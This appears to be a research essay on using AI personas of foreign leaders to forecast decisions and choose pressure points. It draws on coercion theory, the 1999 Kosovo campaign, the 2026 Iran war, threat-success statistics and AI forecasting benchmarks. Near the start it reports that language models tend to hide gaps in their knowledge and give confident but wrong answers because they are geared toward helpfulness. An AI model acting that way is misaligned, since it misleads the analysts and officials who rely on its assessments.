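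All these errors are hard to notice because the text reads so well. A model playing a president always gives an answer, so gaps in its information are harder to see than a missing number in a table. At a panel described in NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), the researcher Rebecca Hersman warned that models tend not to reveal gaps in their knowledge because they are geared toward being helpful. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in the CIA's journal in June 2026, similarly warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses.

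Asking the persona for its reasons only partly helps. The George Mason instructions required a short rationale for each move, and the model tended to describe what the move would achieve instead of why it had rejected the alternatives. Wolfe recommends requiring a fuller explanation each turn. That would make the moves easier to criticise, but a language model can write a persuasive reason for almost any decision, including one it reached by chance.

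### Are they useful anyway?

Rozi argues that simulations expose planners to options they might not otherwise consider. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that cheaper games could let more people take part and bring more varied ideas into foreign policy. For these purposes, an answer only has to be plausible enough to be worth preparing for, even if it is unlikely. Supporters mostly do not claim that a persona can reveal what a leader is thinking. The officials in Davis and Arquilla's 1990 war game might have benefited from a machine that could argue the other side without fatigue or career risk.

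The published evidence for this benefit is thin. Rozi reports that Vannevar's software "accurately predicted four scenarios" that occurred during Talisman Sabre 25, a large American and Australian exercise in 2025, but does not say how many predictions it made, so its success rate is unknown. At best, the software predicted the actions of the people who designed and played the exercise, who were presumably not Chinese or Russian commanders.

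This argument also conflicts somewhat with the finding that simulated people are too alike, since a thousand runs of one model may produce few new ideas. In Solopova and colleagues' study, agreement among the models fell slightly when the students' choices were included. In a fair test, experienced planners would first list the adversary's options, and the software would be scored on how many options it added that the planners accepted as worth preparing for. None of the three studies did this, although it would be much easier than testing whether a forecast of Putin is correct.

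Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play as experts do in matrix games, where players argue about what each move would achieve. Cohen notes that people have grudges and friendships and forget things, while a model draws on more information than any real adviser has. Some of this seems fixable, since a developer can withhold documents from a persona or write a grudge into its profile. Cohen also doubts that models can capture how people behave in groups. This objection is harder to answer, because a leader's decision often depends on who is in the room and who is afraid to speak. Zhu and colleagues' simulated groups often reached collective results similar to those of human groups, but with a different amount of disagreement along the way.

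Matlin (2026) is stricter, arguing in *Position* that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that others can check. Until then, Matlin argues, such games should be used to find faults in the models themselves. Matlin also warns of "decision laundering", which presumably means presenting a decision already made as the finding of a game. This would be easy with a persona, because an official who dislikes the virtual president's first answer can reword the question and ask again.

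Matlin's rule seems right for any output that gives a probability or recommends a threat. It is probably too strict for brainstorming, since a planner can discard a chatbot's bad idea as easily as a colleague's. But the two uses are hard to keep separate once analysts have the software, because an analyst who asks for ten things a president might do can also ask which one he will choose, and get an answer.

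## What past attempts to coerce leaders show

Anyone who recommends a pressure point assumes that the leader has it and that acting on it will produce the predicted decision. Governments relied on these assumptions long before software could suggest pressure points, so we can test them against past threats. In Kosovo in 1999, one of the best-documented cases, American analysts correctly identified what Slobodan Milošević cared about most, but many officials still misjudged what he would do.

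### Threats and assurances

*Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020) traces the modern study of coercion to Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. In the book's first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling argued that to exploit the power to hurt, "one needs to know what an adversary treasures and what scares him". The adversary must also understand which behaviour will bring on the violence and which will prevent it. A threat therefore needs an assurance, which can be implicit, that a leader who complies will avoid the punishment.

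Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose conceding would cost a leader *C* and the threatened punishment would cost *H*. The leader expects the punishment with probability *p*₁ after defying the demand and *p*₂ after complying with it. Complying is the better choice only if:

*C* < (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *H*

If *C* is 50, *H* is 100, *p*₁ is 0.8 and *p*₂ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 70 and the leader should concede. A leader who suspects that the attack will come anyway might put *p*₂ at 0.6. The right-hand side then falls to 20, and doubling the punishment raises it to 40, which is still less than *C*. If the two probabilities are equal, the right-hand side is zero and no threat will work, however frightening.

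Whether something is a pressure point depends partly on what the leader believes about the government applying the pressure. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling wrote that the hardest part of deterrence is communicating one's own intentions.

Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collects several reasons why compellence may be harder than deterrence. Giving in may invite further demands, it is humiliating, and people resist losses more strongly than they pursue gains. A profile might help estimate how much a particular leader minds humiliation. It is less useful for estimating the leader's fear of further demands, which also depends on the other side's strength and past behavior.

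The political scientist Robert Pape was more sceptical. His *Bombing to Win* (1996) distinguished punishment, which hurts a population or its economy, from denial, which convinces a leader that his military plan will fail. He argued that punishment with conventional bombs rarely works, because people in modern states endure a great deal for goals they value and tend to blame the attacker. In the formula, punishment raises *H* while denial lowers *C*, because a leader who expects to lose a province anyway gives up little by conceding it. Pape also doubted that killing leaders or cutting them off from their forces would produce concessions. If he was right, whether a leader concedes depends less on his private fears than on the state of his army.

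### Kosovo: the forecasts

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, itself part of Yugoslavia, and most of its people were ethnic Albanians. In early 1999 Serbian forces were fighting a guerrilla movement there, the Kosovo Liberation Army. NATO told Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, to sign the Rambouillet Agreement or face bombing. The agreement would have put a NATO-led force in the province and let "the will of the people" help decide its status after three years. Milosevic refused, and the bombing began on 24 March.

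In a National Intelligence Estimate from November 1998, American intelligence described Milosevic as "susceptible to outside pressure" (quoted in Gellman, 1999, *The Path to Crisis*). It judged that he would accept a new status for Kosovo only when he believed his power was in danger. Hosmer (2001), in *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, likewise concluded that Milosevic weighed his options almost entirely by how they might affect his hold on power.

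Forecasts of what Milošević would do varied much more. In late January, the CIA's daily report said he might assume that he could absorb a limited attack. In one February scenario, he would accept NATO troops if he got a face-saving formula, and in another he would concede just enough to avoid bombing. At least one of these forecasts was likely to look accurate afterwards. According to Gellman, policymakers expected him to attack the guerrillas but did not foresee that he would try to empty Kosovo of Albanians, so they made no military plans to stop him. His forces expelled about 863,000 people.

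Many allied leaders expected Milosevic to yield within days, but he held out until 3 June, and the campaign lasted 78 days. Hosmer thinks two precedents misled them. Limited bombing had helped end the war in Bosnia in 1995, and Milosevic had backed down over Kosovo under a NATO threat in October 1998. But Kosovo mattered more to him than Bosnia. He had risen to power as the defender of its Serbs, and his party held more than 20 parliamentary seats there because of an Albanian boycott and stuffed ballot boxes. By March, more than 91 per cent of Serbians in one survey opposed letting NATO troops in.

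Some of Slobodan Milošević's advisers reportedly told him that bombing would rally the public behind him, while foreign troops in Kosovo might cost him his office. His wish to stay in power therefore gave him a reason to refuse allied demands. Analysts had correctly identified that wish as a pressure point, but allied leaders wrongly expected it to make him give in.

Milosevic also misjudged NATO. Hosmer argues that Milosevic expected something like the four-day bombing of Iraq in December 1998. He also expected the refugees and civilian deaths to divide the allies, and Russia to go on supporting him.

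### The pressures on Milosevic and his circle

Declassified memos show that the White House looked for other ways to make Milosevic concede after the first weeks of bombing failed. *Kosovo* (Berger, 1999), a 12 April memo by President Clinton's national security adviser, described efforts to limit Serbia's fuel supplies, disrupt its economy and restrict Milosevic's access to offshore accounts. The administration was asking Congress for enough money to bomb for another six months, and Berger promised to make sure Milosevic knew. American diplomats were also urging Russia to press him. To make conceding easier, they had stopped insisting on the exact text of Rambouillet and now spoke of an "international security force" instead of a NATO-led one.

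Clinton's advisers disagreed about how Milosevic would react to the most serious threat, an invasion. Some thought that preparing for one would frighten him into accepting NATO's terms. Others thought it would harden Serb attitudes and rally people around him. Vice President Al Gore worried that he would never agree, whatever the damage. An adversary model would have needed a number for the effect of invasion preparations, but the advisers disagreed about whether they would make Milosevic more or less likely to accept the terms.

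Richard Holbrooke had negotiated with Milosevic over Bosnia and Kosovo and knew him better than most American officials. In April he wrote a short profile of him, which the Clinton Library released together with the State Department's *Kosovo Diplomatic Strategy* (1999). Holbrooke asked whether Milosevic had lost his mind and pointed to "bizarre reversals in the refugee flow" as a sign of growing irrationality, though he called such questions highly speculative. Hosmer describes the expulsions as a planned campaign to crush the guerrillas, change the province's population and make the bombing look counterproductive. If Hosmer is right, Holbrooke mistook a cruel and unsuccessful strategy for a sign of irrationality.

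Other parts of Holbrooke's profile were more accurate. He suspected Milosevic had expected a short, survivable attack, and Hosmer later concluded the same. He also thought the men around Milosevic would want to save themselves. By June those associates, some of whose factories NATO had bombed, were reportedly pressing for a settlement. But they did not overthrow him, and he stayed in office until he lost an election in 2000.

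Meanwhile, the Americans were undermining their own assurance. Berger reported on 6 April that Clinton's advisers wanted to step up efforts to remove Milosevic whether or not he made a deal. Holbrooke called regime change the most important goal but advised staying vague about it in public. A leader whose main concern is keeping power has little reason to concede to people who plan to remove him anyway. The UN war crimes tribunal announced Milosevic's indictment in late May, which should have weakened the assurance further. He still conceded a week later.

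### Why he gave in

Hosmer attributes the concession mainly to Milosevic's fear of what NATO would do next. On 2 June, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin and the Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari brought NATO's terms to Belgrade. Milosevic and his colleagues took them as an ultimatum backed by Russia and expected NATO to destroy the country's remaining bridges, factories and power stations if they refused. A long power cut would have threatened the heating in 75 per cent of Serbian homes that winter. The public had also grown tired of the war, so conceding was less dangerous for Milosevic than it had been in March. The final terms gave him some political cover because they did not mention a referendum and allowed NATO troops only into Kosovo, not the rest of Yugoslavia.

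The Serbian leaders overestimated NATO's freedom to escalate. Allied commanders were frustrated by limits on what they could bomb, and Hosmer thinks the war might have lasted longer if Milosevic had known about those limits. A model that gave its simulated Milosevic accurate information about NATO would therefore have made him more stubborn than the real one.

Milosevic's surrender has three main rival explanations. The military historian John Keegan, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Verbatim Special*, wrote that it proved "a war can be won by airpower alone". Others, according to Time, thought he gave in because NATO seemed to be reconsidering a ground invasion. Still others credited Russian and Finnish diplomacy. Hosmer treats the invasion threat as a lesser factor, because an adequate force would have taken two to three months to deploy.

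These explanations are difficult to separate. Hosmer also reports that Russia abandoned Milosevic partly because it believed an invasion was coming, and the loss of Russian support made the June ultimatum so alarming. The invasion threat may therefore have put pressure on Milosevic by changing Russia's position, even if it hardly frightened his government directly. An analyst who ranked the pressures one at a time would probably miss this indirect effect.

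Hosmer had no internal Serbian records or in-depth interviews with the main decision-makers, and he calls his conclusions somewhat speculative. He relies partly on Milosevic's own explanation, but Milosevic had just given up a province and had good reason to tell his people that he had saved them from something worse. The Air Force also had an interest in bombing getting the credit. But Hosmer found that attacks on the Serbian army, which used most of the bombs, probably did little to bring about the settlement. This counts against Pape's view that denial works better than punishment, though a supporter of Pape could reply that the threat of invasion was a form of denial.

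### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. His death tested whether the Islamic Republic would collapse without him (Yeganeh, 2026, *Why Decapitation Doesn’t Necessarily Defeat a Regime*).

American intelligence had mostly predicted that an attack would not topple Iran's government. About a week before the war, the National Intelligence Council completed a classified report which found that even a large-scale assault was unlikely to oust the country's military and clerical establishment, according to a *Washington Post* story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Price and Jalonick (2026) reported the same conclusion for the Associated Press. Banco (2026), in *Prior to Iran attacks, CIA assessed Khamenei would be replaced by IRCG*, reported that the agency expected figures from the Revolutionary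 Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, to take over if Khamenei died. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* adds that the CIA gave this as one possibility and did not predict any outcome with certainty. In January, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told senators that "no one knows what would take over", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Leadership Transition in Iran*.

By 9 March Khamenei's son Mojtaba had succeeded him. Military Times' *Prewar US intel found intervention in Iran wasn’t likely to change leadership* (2026) described Mojtaba's views as probably even more hardline than his father's. In June, after months of war, the ruling system was still in place and the opposition was divided, according to Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026).

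The council's main forecast was right, and the CIA was right to expect a hardliner, though the successor was a cleric and not a Guard commander. But these forecasts were about institutions and did not require a detailed psychological profile of anyone. Pape's general doubts about killing leaders were consistent with them. There is no public evidence that AI leader modelling contributed to the forecasts or to the decision to attack.

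The war also shows how easily a profile of one person can lose its value. Killing Khamenei made decades of material about him much less useful for predicting Iran's decisions. His son had rarely spoken in public, so analysts probably had far less than Hermann's minimum of 50 interview answers. U.S. assurances were also unclear. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the war was not aimed at regime change, while President Trump said he would like to see it. An Iranian official who wanted to end the strikes could not easily tell which concession would be enough.

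### How often threats work

Sechser compiled the most useful public list of compellent threats, with 210 cases between 1918 and 2001. In each case, one or more states explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as who held a territory, and threatened force if it refused. The list excludes threats between countries already at war, so the June 1999 ultimatum does not count as a separate case. The target fully complied in 87 cases (41.4 per cent), sometimes only after the other side had used force.

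| Threats | Full compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger did not spend more | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger made a show of force | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
| No show of force | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |

Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent. This may not conflict with Sechser's 18.2 per cent, which is based on only 33 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 34 per cent. Sechser also cites a 2009 study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, which found that states with a nuclear advantage tend to win crises more often. Dziubinski (2004), in *Compellence*, found that success dropped rapidly after 1945 and stayed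 low, although states kept making threats about as often. An average that includes the 1920s and 1930s may therefore overstate the chance of success in a modern crisis.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a threat work. Sechser's figures seem to support the view that costly signals, such as moving troops, help. But *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a study of American presidents' compellent threats since 1970 based on more than 124,000 archival documents, casts doubt on standard theories about such signals, reputation and assurances. Schelling may still be right about assurances, but their effect is hard to detect in the record because historians seldom know what a leader expected to happen after complying.

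### Why the record is weak training data

A developer training a model on this history would have about two and a half cases a year, involving very different countries and demands. Only 23 of Sechser's cases involve a demand to remove or replace particular officials. With so few cases, a success rate near 40 per cent would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The same leader may also react differently to similar threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Kosovo* notes that the threat of air strikes worked on Milosevic in late 1998, at least for a while, but a similar threat failed a few months later.

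Governments also choose when to make threats, which can make the statistics misleading. Suppose a strong state has 100 disputes. In 60 of them the opponent gives way after a private hint, so no threat enters the dataset. The strong state threatens the other 40 opponents, who are more stubborn, and 14 comply, a success rate of 35 per cent. A weak state also has 100 disputes but makes threats only in the 40 that look promising, and 24 opponents comply, a rate of 60 per cent. These invented rates are close to Sechser's real ones for challengers with larger and smaller military budgets. A model trained on such data would learn that strength makes threats less effective, although the strong state got its way 74 times and the weak one only 24.

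Another explanation, from Sechser, is that targets resist strong states because they fear further demands. Both explanations could be true, and the success rates alone cannot show how much each contributes. In his comparison with earlier wars, Hosmer finds four conditions that held when air attacks or the threat of them helped to end six wars, including the leader's belief that waiting would not bring better terms. But all six leaders gave in, so to know whether the conditions predict a concession, he would also need to look for wars in which they held and the leader fought on.

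Even the outcomes of past threats are uncertain. Lebow and Stein (1990) argued that successful deterrence is hard to identify because researchers have to infer what the would-be attacker intended. Compellence is easier to observe, since the target has to do something, but its motive may stay secret for decades. Some threats are also insincere. In July 1914 Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum that it hoped Serbia would reject, to justify a war. Sechser deliberately keeps insincere threats from the period he covers in the dataset, because leaders at the time could not reliably recognise them. A model trained to find effective threats would count them as failures, although the governments that made them may have got what they wanted.

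Finally, governments rarely apply one pressure at a time. Milosevic faced bombing, fuel restrictions, action against his offshore accounts, Russian diplomacy, talk of invasion, an indictment and efforts to remove him. Seven pressures that can each be present or absent make 128 combinations, and the dataset has only 210 cases. Language models could help researchers extract more detail from archives like the one behind *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*. But American archives mostly record what Americans wanted and believed, and researchers lack evidence about why the other side's leader gave in or refused.

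The record is more useful as a base rate, meaning how often threats work in general, before considering evidence about a particular case. About four in ten of the 210 threats in Sechser's list worked, so if software gives a new threat an 80 per cent chance of success, officials should ask why it is so much more promising. The way governments select their threats is less of a problem for this comparison, because a threat that officials are seriously considering has already passed the same kind of selection.

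## How accuracy is measured, and what the record shows

Comparing an 80 per cent forecast with the base rate can suggest that the figure is too high, but an agency can learn how far to trust the software in general only by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. It also has to decide whether it is testing the forecasts or the leader's profile, since a system can forecast a leader's choices well from a mistaken profile.

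### Four things to test

Testers can ask four separate questions about a system that models leaders, and each needs its own evidence:

- Does the profile measure what it claims to? Two coders who agree may share a mistake, so testers need evidence from outside the speeches, such as private recordings, or behaviour that the profile predicted in advance.
- Does the forecast come true? Testers need a deadline and an event defined so precisely that two people would agree on whether it happened.
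- Are the probabilities calibrated? Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events occur, so about 70 in every 100 events given a 70 per cent chance should happen. Testers need a lot of forecasts, because with only 100 of them luck alone could produce anything from about 61 to 79.
- Does the suggested pressure cause the change? Testers need to know what the leader would have done without it, which nobody can observe directly.

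Judging the quality of written analysis takes more than one person. In *Better Together*, fifteen raters assessed 64 reports on hypothetical problems, using criteria based on the American intelligence community's standards. Single raters were unreliable, and the paper recommends using at least three. These were general intelligence reports, but a narrative profile of a leader is the same kind of document, so a single reviewer's judgment of one is probably unreliable too.

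### The Brier score

Researchers usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared error:

B = Σ (*f* − *o*)² ÷ *N*

- *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, from 0 to 1.
- *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
- *N* is the number of forecasts, and Σ adds up the squared errors for all of them.

A lower Brier score is better. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely can expect to score 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming it is certain. Some researchers add the squared errors for "it happens" and "it does not happen", which doubles every score, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

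### Warning of rare attacks

Suppose a leader decides to attack in 1 per cent of months. A warning system catches 90 per cent of these decisions and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other months. Over 10,000 months, the results would be:

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings, about 15 per cent, are right. Quiet months are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are attacks.

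A warning from this system is still useful because it raises the estimated risk from 1 per cent to 15 per cent. That increase justifies checking the satellite images again or telephoning an ambassador, but not mobilising an army. An official who has heard only that the system "catches 90 per cent of attacks" may easily think each warning is 90 per cent likely to be right.

A forecaster who says 1 per cent every month never warns of anything, yet gets a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks superb. If the software reports 100 per cent with a warning and zero without one, it scores 0.0505, about five times worse. If it instead reports the correct probabilities, 15 per cent with a warning and 0.1 per cent without one, it scores 0.0086, only 13 per cent better than the forecaster who never warns. Anyone buying such a system should therefore ask for the catch rate, the false alarms and the share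 of warnings that prove correct, as well as the average score.

The score also penalizes a missed attack and a false alarm of the same size equally, although officials do not consider them equally bad. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) note in *Judging political judgment* that analysts whose only error was missing World War III should not expect public acclaim.

Confirming the 90 per cent catch rate would also take decades. At this base rate the leader attacks about once every eight years, so ten attacks would take more than eighty years. If the system caught nine of the ten, its true catch rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 56 to nearly 100 per cent. Testers could get more attacks by pooling many leaders, but that would test the method in general rather than the profile of this particular leader.

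### Human forecasters

Intelligence agencies rarely measure the accuracy of their own forecasts. The best public exception is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which analyzes 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa by 15 Canadian government analysts. Between 2005 and 2011, the analysts assigned a numerical probability to each forecast in internal drafts that policymakers did not see. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

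The analysts did very well. In 94 per cent of cases they were on the right side of 50 per cent, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The 0.240 measures how uncertain the events were, and is also the score someone would have got by always giving the base rate. The 0.182 is credit for discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that did not. The 0.016 is a penalty for poor calibration, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. For example, events they called 75 per cent likely tended to happen more often than that.

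Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers because they were too vague to judge. They also left out forecasts that used words such as "could" without a number. When they put each group back with middling values, the score rose only to 0.090 and 0.097 respectively, so the exclusions do not explain the good result.

They also showed that a simple correction would have removed most of the underconfidence, by changing 75 per cent to 90, 90 per cent to 100 and so on. This works on average, but it also changes 10 per cent to zero. One of the analysts' forecasts gave a 10 per cent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and after the correction ministers would have read that there was no chance of this.

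Tetlock and Mellers doubted that the questions were very hard. More than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, and 96 per cent looked less than a year ahead. The experts who sorted the questions by difficulty did so after the outcomes were known, when an event that didn't happen can seem never to have been likely. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be scored, and again found very good calibration and too much caution. It found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results. That answers part of the objection, but there is no agreed scale of difficulty for political questions. Both sides accept that accountability may have made these analysts more careful.

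The bigger limitation for leader modelling is that the excellent score does not cover conditional judgments ("if X happens, then Y is likely") or explanations of why something had happened. Mandel and Barnes had to set aside both types, which made up 15 per cent and 25 per cent, respectively, of the 3,881 judgments in the reports. A recommended pressure point involves both, because it is a conditional judgment that rests on an explanation.

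Between 2011 and 2015 the US intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran a competition in which it paid five university groups to forecast hundreds of events of the sort analysts deal with, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea (*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*). Tetlock and Mellers's group won, using volunteer forecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers two years of the competition, with 743 participants, 199 events and more than 150,000 forecasts. Some people were consistently better than others, and they tended to be more intelligent, better informed and more open-minded. Training in probability and working in teams also helped. Teams did about 10 per cent better than individuals, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian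 Networks* (2026) counts more than 9,000 participants and 600 questions over all the group's years.

Its best teams had Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts'. It is less clear whether such methods beat American intelligence analysts. Tetlock and Mellers cite a newspaper column that said they reportedly did. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner compared a prediction market inside the intelligence community with its written reports. The reports seldom gave numbers, so readers had to guess the probability each one implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* points out that these guesses closely matched the readers' own opinions, so the comparison may have tested the readers more than the reports.

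### AI forecasters

AI forecasters have quickly caught up with professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports the latest contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce.

When the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A gap of 0.26 points means that the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 0.3 per cent lower than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap was 20 points, or about 18 per cent lower. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Adding more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 lost by 12 points.

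Another test, ForecastBench, gives a similar result. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists its 2024 Brier scores as 0.096 for superforecasters, who had exceptional records in earlier tournaments, 0.122 for the best language model with access to the crowd's forecast, and 0.136 for the best without it. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets.

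Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. These complaints are fair, and the institute partly concedes them in its caveats. But the Metaculus professionals could read one another's forecasts, and they have stayed only slightly ahead of AI.

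ForecastBench showed both human and machine forecasters the current market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 sets of forecasts with those prices. After adjusting for the number of tests, it found that 442 sets were clearly less accurate than the market and none was clearly more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to the market's accuracy. A forecaster could therefore have beaten most of the others on these questions by copying the market price.

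These contests also include many questions that have little to do with a leader's private decisions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether July will be the warmest on record. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) is the nearest public test to the military problem. It gave several models the news published before each of 11 moments at the start of the 2026 war with Iran, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The war began after the models' training ended, so they could not have learned about it in training.

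The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors, which is where a leader model would have to work. On 27 February, they were asked whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated that approach much less likely, because the size of the American deployment had created its own pressure to act. The attack came the next day. One question about one decision does not show that one model is better than the others at predicting presidents' decisions.

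Li and colleagues rightly treat the exercise as a case study, not a benchmark. They chose which moments to test after the events had happened, which favours questions that turned out to matter. Later news may also have leaked into the answers. One answer they print under 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which their timeline dates to 3 March. The leak could have come from the full articles they collected from the web, since news sites often update a page without changing its original date.

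### The forecasts before Russia invaded Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the best-known recent case of governments forecasting a single leader's decision. In late 2021 Russia massed troops near the border, and American and British officials warned their allies that Vladimir Putin was preparing a full invasion. President Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow that November to caution Putin against it. French and German officials saw the same buildup but mostly doubted that he would attack. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv at the time and had to leave by road.

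General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to be enormously costly and thought Russia had other options. The cost estimate was sound, but Putin evidently did not share it and seems to have expected a quick victory. As with Milosevic, accurate information would have made a simulation less realistic, in this case by making the simulated Putin too cautious.

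The Americans and British probably also had better secret sources, so differences in interpretation don't fully explain the disagreement. Many of the American officials who correctly predicted the decision to invade also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

If Washington had put the chance of invasion at 90 per cent and Paris at 20 (both figures are invented), their Brier scores would have been 0.01 and 0.64. Even a gap this large wouldn't show whose method was better, because it comes from one event. In the spring of 2021 Russia had also massed troops on the border and then pulled some back without invading, so a government that forecast war every time would have been wrong. To compare the methods, we would need each government's probabilities for both build-ups and for many other crises.

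Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) mention in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* that the American company Rhombus Power used AI to make "reportedly accurate predictions" of the invasion. They do not say how many other invasions the company predicted, so the claim has the same weakness as Vannevar's about Talisman Sabre.

### Why leaders are hard to predict, and how little anyone has tested

In April 2025, after interviewing officials, academics and companies, Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical crises with high accuracy. They were writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. General forecasting has improved a lot since then, but the two obstacles they describe remain.

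One problem is a lack of data. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but rare political events differ from common ones in more than scale. Most conflict datasets contain dozens or hundreds of cases, and Balakrishnan and colleagues would like tens of thousands, including data on leaders' beliefs and biases.

The other obstacle is that individuals are hard to predict. A leader may act on impulse or seize an opportunity that did not exist the week before. Advisers and dissenters can change the decision, and someone who intends to deceive leaves misleading data. People nobody was watching can also matter, such as the Tunisian fruit seller whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore expect AI to be better at recognising that a country is volatile than at predicting when something will happen. They also suggest that "digital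 twins" of leaders could come very close to showing how a leader thinks, but they offer no test results for this, and public tests of persona simulations have so far given the idea little support.

In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (July 2026), Pozniak and Sania tried to count the public research that evaluates AI for foreign policy. They searched 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, mostly by title and abstract, and found 12 relevant papers. Seven test AI on stand-ins for diplomacy, such as the board game *Diplomacy*. The other five deal more directly with real statecraft, on subjects such as escalation in war games and bias about disputed territory. Judging by their titles, none of the five tests whether software can predict what a particular leader will do.

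The true number is probably somewhat higher, because Pozniak and Sania cite a benchmark of models' foreign-policy preferences and another on votes in the UN Security Council, and neither is among their twelve papers. The percentage also means little, because most of the 79,954 records were on topics unrelated to foreign policy. But even if they missed half of the relevant papers, the total would be only 24.

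Pozniak and Sania describe four gaps in this work. The settings are too simple, often with one or two measures of success and a fixed set of choices. Researchers have no shared public data from real diplomacy, because states will not release it. Hardly anyone evaluates trust, emotion or cultural understanding. Studies also define success so differently that their results cannot be compared. One system's high score on trade bargaining, for example, is little help in judging another meant to keep a ceasefire. Pozniak and Sania acknowledge that governments and contractors may have classified tests, so the gaps could be smaller in practice than they appear in published research.

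### Why live results are scarce

A government can get around secrecy by scoring its own software in private, but it still has to wait for outcomes, and any one leader makes few decisions about war. Asking ten questions about the same crisis helps less than it seems to, since one surprise can decide all ten. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a forecaster who bets everything on one such event has an even chance of appearing highly accurate.

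Warnings can also change what happens. In the example above, officials receive 90 correct warnings. If they act on each one and deter half of the predicted attacks, 45 take place. The share of warnings followed by an attack falls from 15 to 8 per cent, and the apparent catch rate falls from 90 to 82 per cent, although the warnings helped officials prevent 45 attacks. Before the invasion of Ukraine, the United States published intelligence about Russia's plans, partly to try to stop them. If Putin had called off the invasion, many people would have concluded that the Americans had been wrong.

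### Tests that an agency could run

Sealed forecasts avoid some of these problems. Before an event, the software records an exact question, a deadline and a probability. A separate office then locks the record away from the people handling the crisis, so the forecast cannot influence their decision and nobody can edit it afterwards. The Canadian analysts recorded numbers for more than six years without putting them in finished reports, so agencies can do most of this. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes two other practices worth copying, from the spring 2026 round of the Metaculus contests. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and they chose the ten best bots by their scores on a different set of questions from the one used for the comparison.

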